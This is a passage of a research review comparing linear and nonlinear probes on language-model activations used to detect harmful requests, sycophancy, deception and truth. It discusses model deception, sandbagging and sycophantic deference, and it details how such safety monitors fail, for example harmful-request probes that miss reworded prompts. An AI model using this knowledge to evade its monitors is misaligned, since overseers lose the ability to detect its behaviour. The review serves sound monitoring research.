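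If half of the 1,700 test prompts are harmful, half a point corresponds to only eight to ten prompts. Two equally good probes that disagree on 5% of the prompts would typically differ by about nine correct answers by chance. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a new seed changes the training but not the test prompts. The polynomial's gain of 1.35 points on GPT-OSS, about 25 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance.

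The bilinear probe uses only products of activation coordinates, but its F1 is close to the linear probe's on every model. Evidently, very different functions of the same activations can classify these prompts about equally well.

### Validation scores and the choice of layer

The MLP's lead over the linear probe looked larger on the validation prompts, which came from the same data as the training prompts:

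| Model | MLP's lead, validation | MLP's lead, test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.80 | −0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.02 | 0.53 |

The two largest leads mostly or entirely disappeared on the test prompts, while Gemma's barely changed and GPT-OSS's grew. One possible reason for the drops is that people labelled the test prompts, while GPT-4 checked many of the training labels. A flexible probe may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4's labelling or to the synthetic prompts.

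The polynomial probe's lead over the linear probe also depends on the layer. Oldfield and colleagues tested both probes at six layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored highest on validation prompts at layer 12, where the polynomial probe led by 1.73 points on validation prompts but only 0.16 on test prompts. The main comparison used layer 16, where the polynomial probe led by more than one point on test prompts. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, both probes again scored highest on validation prompts at layer 12, and the polynomial probe's lead fell from 1.20 points on validation prompts to 0.39 on test prompts.

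Gemma shows the same pattern. Moving from layer 40 to layer 32 raised the linear probe's test F1 from 86.86 to 88.03 and the polynomial probe's from 88.50 to 88.86, which halved the gap between them. The linear probe at layer 32 came close to the MLP at layer 40 (88.20). The polynomial probe seems to depend less on the choice of layer, which is useful to an operator who can't test many layers. A comparison at one arbitrary layer can therefore exaggerate the linear probe's disadvantage.

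Changing how a probe combines tokens and layers may improve it more than changing its classifier. On WildGuardMix with Llama-3.2-3B, Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention pooling, which is itself nonlinear, improved performance several times as much as the polynomial did.

### Kinds of harm and standards of harm

The polynomial's average gain was small, but its gains on some categories of prompt were larger. At layer 40 of Gemma, it was almost 10% more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination. On some categories it was also up to 6% more accurate than an MLP built to stop early on easy prompts.

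These are the best results from a long list of categories, at a layer where the linear probe was relatively weak. If the test prompts were spread evenly over WildGuardMix's 13 kinds of risk, each kind would have at most about 130 prompts, so a 10% gain would be about 13 prompts. An operator who cares about privacy has a reason to test a polynomial probe, but would need more privacy prompts to know whether it helps.

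Oldfield and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset, BeaverTails, where the polynomial again matched or beat the MLPs. The probes were meant to classify questions, but BeaverTails labels each question together with its answer, so a dangerous question with a safe answer can count as harmless. They call these labels a noisy proxy for harmful prompts, and the noise makes small differences between probes hard to interpret.

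They also applied the WildGuardMix probes to other datasets. They caution that a probe trained on one standard for what should be allowed does not always work on data labelled under a different standard. A nonlinear boundary can't fix this, because the correct answers have changed.

The same issue affects the comparison with language-model monitors. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, the linear probe at layer 40 had an F1 of 86.86, about the same as GPT-4o-mini (86.63) and ten points higher than Llama-Guard-3-8B (76.85), a model trained to classify unsafe content. Unlike the two monitors, the probe was trained on WildGuardMix, so it had the advantage of learning the dataset's own labeling standard.

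### Linear and MLP probes on attention heads

The direct evidence on sycophancy is much more limited. Genadi and colleagues compare linear and MLP probes on two small models in an appendix, and report the MLPs' accuracies only as a heat map.

In the main experiment, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and were then challenged on each answer. Gemma kept a correct answer on 31% of the questions and abandoned a correct answer on 21%. A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6% accuracy, and an MLP probe was hardly more accurate.

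The wording of the replies might explain such a high score. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the other with a polite disagreement. If most replies follow this pattern, a probe applied to them could score well just by detecting apologies.

When Genadi and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for sycophancy on each attention head, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. More heads did with two-layer MLP probes. They expected this because MLPs are more expressive, but suspected that some of the additional heads carried information that merely correlates with sycophancy.

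They then steered the models with directions from each kind of probe. Qwen3-235B judged the answers in this test, while GPT-4o judged those in the main experiments. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the user's challenge. The paper labels these figures "Sycophancy Rate" and marks lower values as better, but its conclusion that linear steering worked better on Gemma makes sense only if the figures are accuracies.

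| Steering | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, after challenge | Llama, first answer | Llama, after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Linear probe's direction | 51.2 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| MLP probe's direction | 42.0 | 32.9 | 39.0 | 37.8 |

The linear direction raised Gemma's accuracy after the challenge by almost 10 percentage points, while the MLP's direction lowered it by 3. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, so the changes would be 16 and 5 questions. On Llama, the results for the two directions differed by only 3 questions.

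The MLP's poor steering result is no reason to think that it is a worse detector, because the test was unfair to it. Genadi and colleagues steered by adding the MLP's final weights, v, to the activation. Each of these weights belongs to a hidden unit, not to a coordinate of the activation, so adding v treats the seventh hidden unit as the seventh coordinate, although nothing in the training lines them up. The direction that raises the MLP's score fastest combines the input weights of all the active units, and it can change from one activation to the next. Genadi and colleagues also reused the number of heads and the steering strength that had worked best for the linear probes.

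### Predicting how far a model leans towards the user

A second comparison appears to favour MLPs strongly. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer. In each conversation, a user described a worry or personal experience, asked a multiple-choice science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

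At the end of each sentence of reasoning, Duszenko measured how likely the model was to choose the correct answer and how likely it was to choose the user's. Linear and MLP probes then had to predict the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities from the activation. The scores are R², the share of the variation that a probe explains:

| Model | Linear R² | MLP R² |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.456 | 0.742 |
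| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.140 | 0.577 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.211 | 0.541 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.280 | 0.482 |

Duszenko concludes that the relationship between activations and the model's confidence is substantially nonlinear. That may be true of this target but not of sycophancy. Suppose an activation stores two things linearly: how far the model leans towards answer A over answer B, and which of the two the user suggested. The target equals the lean towards A when the user suggested B and A is correct, and minus that lean when the user suggested A and B is correct. The target is then a product of two linear features, and an MLP can compute that product itself.

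The linear probes may also have been badly fitted. The paper doesn't give the penalty used for the linear regression or the size of the MLP, and an unpenalised regression on up to 4,096 coordinates can do very badly on new data. The results for Falcon are the most doubtful. In one place the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 79.3% for a linear classifier at layer 34, and in another it reports exactly 50%. A score of exactly 50% usually means that the classifier gave every example the same label, which suggests a failed fit. The MLP's lead was also largest on Falcon.

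The paper describes random 80/20 splits but doesn't say whether all the sentences from one conversation stayed on the same side of each split. If they didn't, that could also have favoured the MLP.

Duszenko used only linear probes for the simpler task of detecting sycophantic sentences, meaning those that committed the model to the user's wrong answer. To find these sentences, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times with each sentence and 20 times without it, and looked for sentences that lowered the rate of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. The probes had 74–85% balanced accuracy at distinguishing these sentences from those that committed the model to the right answer. An MLP trained on the same sentences would have given a more direct comparison of linear and nonlinear probes than the regression.

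With a looser threshold of 20 points, the linear probe scored 91.9% on the Llama-based model, compared with 76.7% for a classifier that used only the words. On Falcon, the word-based classifier scored higher, with 75.9% to the probe's 67.2%. A probe's high accuracy is more informative when a reader of the text alone couldn't match it.

### Agreement, falsehood and deference

A sycophancy probe can also score well by detecting something simpler than sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this in their training data. Their experiment shows how much the data and the pooling rule matter for linear probes. They did not train an MLP probe, so the experiment can't show whether a nonlinear boundary helps.

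They trained five linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three targets. Mass-mean and logistic regression probes read either the last token or the mean over tokens, and a fifth probe combined logistic regression with attention pooling. These are the AUROCs on data from outside the training set:

| Target and test set | Mass-mean, last | Mass-mean, mean | Logistic, last | Logistic, mean | Logistic, attention |
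|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer in honest and deceptive contexts | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

No probe was best throughout. The first deception set has only 54 examples, so the differences among its top scores mean little.

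In the sycophancy data, a user claims to be a professor, states a belief such as "the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and asks what the model believes. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. Replies that agree with a true claim count as candid and make up 29% of the candid examples. A probe that detects only agreement would give these replies the same score as the sycophantic ones.

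That penalty is smaller than it seems. A probe that perfectly detected agreement and nothing else would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree with the user and tie it with the 29% that agree. Its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. On new examples from the training domains, such as cities and Spanish translations, the five probes scored 0.93–0.98, so they must have used more than agreement. On arithmetic they scored 0.80–0.88. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix of replies, detecting agreement could account for nearly all of that performance. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check how well each probe separates sycophantic from genuine agreement.

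Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell much more than AUROC did. The best detector on arithmetic was the mass-mean probe on the last token, and its recall fell from 86% on the training domains to 20% on arithmetic. The other four detectors caught 5% or less of the sycophantic arithmetic replies.

Truth is another possible shortcut in these data, because the sycophantic replies are all false and the candid replies are all true. A perfect truth probe would classify every example correctly but could not tell deference from an ordinary mistake. Adding replies in which the model makes the same false statements when the user has not suggested them would help to separate the two.

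Some evidence suggests that models represent truthfulness and sycophancy differently. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions in Gemma's attention heads with directions for truthfulness. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Steering towards truth made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing correct answers under pressure.

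Opinions also help separate sycophancy from falsehood, because a reply can endorse the user's opinion without stating anything false. Baez and colleagues trained linear probes on factual and opinion sycophancy and reached an AUROC above 0.90 on each. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell by 0.30 when the factual probe was tested on opinion sycophancy and by 0.22 when the opinion probe was tested on factual sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B, the drops were 0.07 and 0.06. A single linear probe trained on both kinds did at least as well as the specialised probes in both models, so the drop in Llama is not evidence that a nonlinear probe is needed.

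### The best detector may not be the best direction for steering

Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether the direction that detects a behaviour best is the one that changes the model's answer most. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, pushed its activations along a probe's direction, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. They scored the effect on Marks and Tegmark's scale, where 1 means the push moved the model's answer as far as a real example of the behaviour would.

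Mean-pooled logistic regression was the best detector of high-stakes conversations, but the mass-mean direction was far better for steering, scoring 1.34 at the strongest setting compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. The mass-mean direction also steered better on the role-play test of deception, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.04. This fits Marks and Tegmark's result for truth in LLaMA-2-13B.

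The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, where the mass-mean probe on the last token detected it best and the attention probe's direction steered most consistently. But Bajwa and Poesio never steered with a last-token direction. The sycophantic and candid replies differ mainly in their final words, and the mass-mean direction used for steering averaged those words with many tokens that were the same in both replies. This averaging may explain the reversal better than anything specific to sycophancy.

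The effect of steering also depends on how researchers measure it. On arithmetic, a moderate push along the mass-mean direction raised the sycophancy of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5. The same push made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, with a score of −0.92, and reduced the coherence of its replies to 4.2 out of 10.

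## Performance on data unlike the training set

A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements can label true negated statements false and false ones true. Probes for harmful requests and deception also do worse on unfamiliar data. When a linear or nonlinear probe fails on new data, the other kind usually fails too. Changing the training data has made a much larger difference than using a nonlinear probe.

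A nonlinear probe's extra flexibility could help or hurt. The probe can fit more accidental cues, such as a combination of topic and phrasing that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. But it can also detect a concept whose direction changes with context, whereas a linear probe uses the same direction in every context. Research on negated statements illustrates both effects.

### Why a truth probe reverses on negated statements

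Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's MLP probe for Meta's LLaMA-30B. They trained it on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested it on scientific facts. At three late layers, it classified 81–83% of the facts correctly. When they negated facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because the probe often labeled true statements false and false ones true.

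Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe and test further. On this account, truth affects an activation along two directions. One is the same for all statements, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. A simple version is:

h = m + y·g + y·p·d

Here m is the average activation, y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector g is the general truth direction, and d is the polarity-dependent one. The product y·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" shift the activation the same way along d.

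For affirmative statements p is always +1, so g and d always appear together and a probe can't tell them apart. The mass-mean direction is then g + d. Applied to a negated statement, it gives this score (after subtracting the average):

s = y(g + d)·(g − d) = y(|g|² − |d|²)

If g is longer than d, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it is no better than guessing, and if d is longer, it gets every answer backwards. For example, let g be (1, 0) and d be (0, 2), with m at zero:

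| Statement | True? | Activation | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The last column shows the result of training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The d terms cancel out of each class average, so the mass-mean direction becomes g, and a linear probe is enough to separate true statements from false ones. The mass-mean probe may still make mistakes if g and d aren't perpendicular, but logistic regression can choose a direction that ignores d as long as g and d aren't parallel.

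Adding only a few negated statements has much less effect. If a share q of the training statements are negated, the mass-mean direction is g + (1 − 2q)d. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies, along with the affirmative versions of the facts they were testing. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%, and they concluded that the probes had probably found some feature other than truth. But those 550 statements were about 3% of the training set, so the mass-mean direction would be g + 0.93d, close to the original g + d. The formula is only a rough guide here because their probe was an MLP, but an MLP can also do well in training while misclassifying most of the negated statements when they are only 3% of the data.

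### When flexibility would help, and when it hurt

If the model had no general truth direction (g = 0) but stored polarity elsewhere in the activation, the label would be another product of two features, which a quadratic or MLP probe can compute but a linear probe can't.

A nonlinear probe could learn to reverse its output for negated statements only from training data that contains both affirmative and negated statements. In Levinstein and Herrmann's first test, every training statement was affirmative, so the MLP had no examples from which to learn the reversal, even though it was able to represent it.

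Levinstein and Herrmann also found a case where flexibility seems to have hurt performance. They tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers for a statement and its negation. A probe can meet this objective by detecting the word "not" rather than truth. To prevent this, they normalised the activations for affirmative and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same average.

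An MLP with 100 hidden units still distinguished affirmative from negated statements after normalisation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy on truth was 55%. A linear probe could hardly have separated the groups this way, because normalisation would make its average score the same for both. It might have found some other useless feature, though, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't report a linear probe's results separately.

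### The layer and the model

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions* shows that whether a truth probe gets negated statements backwards depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both the original and the negated statements.

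The two directions change along with this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts reversal where d dominates and success where g does. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the earlier paper's two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

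Testing only on affirmative statements like those in the training set wouldn't have revealed any of this. An operator who chose layer 6 because its probe was almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements would have deployed a detector that fails on statements containing "not".

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares four types of probe on the same test: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a mass-mean probe and an MLP. The researchers trained them on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between the four probes were negligible.

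The paper attributes the improvement to more capable models having more consistent truth directions. The choice of layer may also be part of the explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so mixed success would be expected. A later layer might have worked on all six topics. But late layers don't work for every model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, including the last.

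### Typos, translation and unusual word order

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* compares linear and MLP probes on altered text, using ten open models and four datasets of true and false statements. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Both types of probe had the same learning rate, number of training passes and choice of layers.

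The paper measures how unusual each altered version is by its perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. It then fits a line relating a probe's AUROC to perplexity. A more negative slope means that the probe gets worse faster:

| Model | True-false statements, linear | True-false statements, MLP | MMLU exam questions, linear | MMLU exam questions, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
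| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.89 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −3.35 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −1.39 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| OLMo-7B, base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.23 | −0.40 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so their units are unclear. The slopes of two probes on the same model and dataset can still be compared, because both probes are run on the same texts.

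On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear and MLP probes both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements and declined at nearly the same rate, so the gap between them barely changed. (The paper's main text swaps their slopes, which differ by only 0.03.) Across the eight models outside the Gemma family, the MLP declined faster in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, the linear probe in 11, and two were ties. Only three of the differences exceed twice their standard error, if the two slopes are treated as independent, and in all three the MLP declined faster on simple statements. This suggests a small disadvantage for the MLP in some models, and there is no sign that it generalizes better.

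The Gemma-3 results are best ignored. Seven of the eight linear slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which would mean that typos and translation had no effect. A linear probe that failed to train would also produce these slopes, since its AUROC would be 0.5 on every version.

The researchers retrained both probes on each altered version, so they measured whether true and false statements remain separable after the change, not whether a probe trained on clean text still works. After retraining, the linear and MLP probes both separated true from false negated statements as well as they had the originals. This suggests that the reversal comes from the training data and not from a loss of information in the activations.

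For typos and translation, the paper concludes that the models' knowledge itself is brittle. Part of the decline could come from how the probes were fitted. The collection of simple statements has about 6,000 examples, and Llama-3.1-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, so both probes had more coordinates than training examples. If altered text weakens the signal, probes trained on so little data would get worse quickly even if the information were still present in the activations. This may be why the largest model appears least robust.

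### Instructions and harder questions

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, linear probes trained with and without the question had almost perpendicular directions. At some layers, a probe trained on plain statements lost much of its accuracy when the question was present.

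The question also helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, and adding the question raised it to 1.00. A prefix of random words of the same length did not have this effect. Without "Answer:", the directions were much like those for plain statements, so the question alone isn't enough. A plausible explanation is that the model is about to output its answer at the "Answer:" cue, and that this answer has a similar form for sums and statements about cities.

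Even with the question, probes trained on simple facts still failed on harder statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version itself reached 0.82, so a useful linear direction existed, but training on the two-city version didn't find it.

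A nonlinear probe might improve most on a linear one in these tasks. Suppose the activation stores the number in the statement, k, and the actual number of German cities, c, so the statement is true when k equals c. A linear probe can only use a weighted difference between them, which has one sign when k is too high and the opposite sign when k is too low. A quadratic probe can use (k − c)², which is zero for every true statement and positive for every false one. The same applies to checking a proposed answer to a sum.

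Poulis and colleagues tested only linear probes and acknowledge that the models might encode truth nonlinearly. Scarce data may also explain some of the poor scores, since the activations had 4,096 coordinates and there were only 1,400 training statements for the five-city task and 700 for each arithmetic task. A nonlinear probe would need more examples, and if it succeeded, it would still be unclear whether the model or the probe had compared the two numbers.

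### Harmful requests and the way they are phrased

Phrasing can mislead a probe for harmful requests, just as negation can mislead a probe for truth. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token of a prompt at the model's last layer. Each training set combined up to 500 requests from one harmful collection with up to 500 from one harmless collection. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

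They then tested the probes on other collections. These are the shares of prompts that some of the probes flagged as harmful, all trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection:

| Model | Harmful training collection | Harmless Dolly prompts | Harmful HarmBench prompts | Harmful AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
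| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training collection, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. Flagging prompts at random would have worked better than the probe did at that threshold. A low catch rate alone would be weaker evidence of failure, because each test collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, and a badly placed threshold could explain the result. Training data also made a large difference in the two Qwen rows, which share a model and type of classifier. Changing the harmful training collection raised the share of AdvBench prompts caught from 2% to 43%.

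Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, the figure rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned how the harmful requests were phrased. They also responded to individual words, flagging as harmful 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words such as "kill".

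These cues were easy to learn because the collections differ so much. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, separated most pairs of collections with over 95% accuracy without using a language model.

On Gemma-3-4B, Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units. Both of these and the support vector machine scored 99.0% on familiar data, but only about 23–30% on prompts that kept the misleading phrasing with harmless content substituted. On the reworded prompts, the MLP scored 90.2% and the support vector machine 82.7%. This result favours the MLP, but it covers only harmless prompts, and a slightly higher threshold for flagging could produce the same gain.

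Wang and colleagues' experiments are too narrow to support their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because they trained every probe on two small collections that differed in phrasing. Adding harmless requests phrased like harmful ones would make phrasing a much less useful cue, but they didn't try this. The models could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the original prompts, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly. Wang and colleagues don't report how the models did on the substituted prompts.

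### Deception and the choice of directions

If probes fail because they use the wrong features, restricting which features they can use might help more than making them more flexible. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained logistic regression on role-play deception and tested it on three other kinds of deception: concealing insider trading in a report, later denying the trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

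They described each activation by its first 100 principal components, which are the directions along which the training activations vary most. They then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would also work on the new data:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Insider trading denial | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
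| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | not reported | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | not reported | 0.662 |
| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The search typically kept 8 to 15 components. With those, a linear probe trained only on role-play data performed almost as well as one trained on the test domain. So role-play data and a linear boundary were enough once the probe could not use the misleading directions.

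The search used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which an operator often won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to identify good components without them. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe brought little or no improvement, because those were the ones that failed to transfer. They had more success when they showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it to rate whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging.

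These results come from one model, one layer and one training set, and every probe was linear. An MLP restricted to the same components might do better or worse. But an unrestricted MLP could use all the misleading directions that the linear probe used, plus combinations of them, and the role-play data provides no way to distinguish them from useful ones.

### Training variety or a different classifier?

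Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare the two remedies in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained classifiers on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Logistic regression was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA and averaged 54.4% on other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole language model for the same task, which can adjust billions of weights instead of a few thousand, gave 79.5% on TruthfulQA and an average of 56.5% on the other datasets.

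Training linear probes on a mixture of more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on types of task outside the mixture to about 70%, about 14 points above the earlier probe. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples per dataset were enough for high performance.

Some of that gain may be misleading. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the wrong answers for many datasets, so a probe could do well on a new task by recognising GPT-4's style. Adding datasets doesn't help if they all share this cue. Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that researchers can label only statements whose truth they can check, so a probe might learn "true and easily verified" and still pass every test they can build. This objection applies equally to linear and nonlinear probes.

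Training data can be useful even when it doesn't resemble the test data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple affirmative and negated statements generally had a higher AUROC on the exam questions in MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may give a cleaner signal, because the model is more likely to know whether they are true.

In the Liars' Bench results described earlier, new training data also made far more difference than a quadratic boundary. Probe architecture has made a large difference mainly when it changed which tokens or layers a probe could use, as with the rolling attention probe on very long prompts.

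The choice between a linear and a nonlinear classifier on a single activation explains little of the success or failure in these experiments, and training data explains much more. The evidence is uneven, however, because Liu and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues, and Yoo and Skapars used only linear probes. A nonlinear probe should benefit most from varied data, since it can learn that a direction reverses between contexts only if its training data includes both. Training linear and MLP probes on one dataset and then on 40, with equal tuning, would test this.

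## What equal accuracy shows about how a concept is stored

When an MLP probe does no better than a linear one, researchers often conclude that the model stores the concept as a direction. That conclusion combines four claims:

- The activations contain information about the label.
- A linear probe can read that information at this layer.
- The information lies along one direction.
- The model uses that direction when it produces its output.

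Equal accuracy suggests that a linear probe can read most of what a similar MLP could. It is much weaker evidence that the information lies along one direction, and almost no evidence that the model uses it. Each of the first two claims can be true even if those after it are false.

### Information that a probe can use

The first claim is rarely in doubt, because the text usually contains the information already. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an extreme case, in which a probe is so powerful that it recovers the model's input from the activations and computes the answer itself. Its success would not be evidence that the model had also computed the answer.

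A more useful measure allows for what the probe can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In the standard mathematical sense it contains everything in the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing. They define the usable information about a label Y in an activation h for a family V of classifiers:

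I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can reach with h as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without h. For a label that is positive half the time, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the label is positive when two features match, the best linear probe gives every example a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes, while it is 1 bit for quadratic probes.

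MLPs can reproduce any linear probe, so the usable information for MLPs is at least as high as for linear probes. The total information is at least as high as either. Equal accuracy means that the two usable amounts are about equal, but the total can still be much higher. For example, if a label is positive when an odd number of three independent features are positive, linear and quadratic probes both extract 0 bits, while a cubic probe extracts the whole bit.

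The same problem arises when both probes do well. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and always 90% confident, extracts 0.53 of the 1 bit in a balanced binary label. If an MLP only matches it, the other 0.47 bits might be absent from the activation or present in a form that neither probe can read. If the linear probe is nearly perfect, the MLP can add almost nothing, but the linear probe's score already shows that the concept is linearly readable.

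Whether a linear probe and an MLP reach equal accuracy also depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family of probes. An MLP trained on a few hundred texts may therefore be much less accurate than the best possible MLP, so if it only matches a linear probe, that doesn't show that the best probes of each kind would be equally accurate.

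The layer matters because computation can make information usable, as decryption does. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations that can be converted into each other are equally useful to an unrestricted classifier. A linear probe's success at layer 15 therefore doesn't show that the concept was linearly readable at layer 5, even if the information was already there.

### Othello-GPT

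The best-known misleading gap between probes comes from the Othello model mentioned earlier. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

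Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. MLP probes did far better than linear ones, and they concluded that the model's representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the error rates at each probe's best layer:

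| Source | Probe | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
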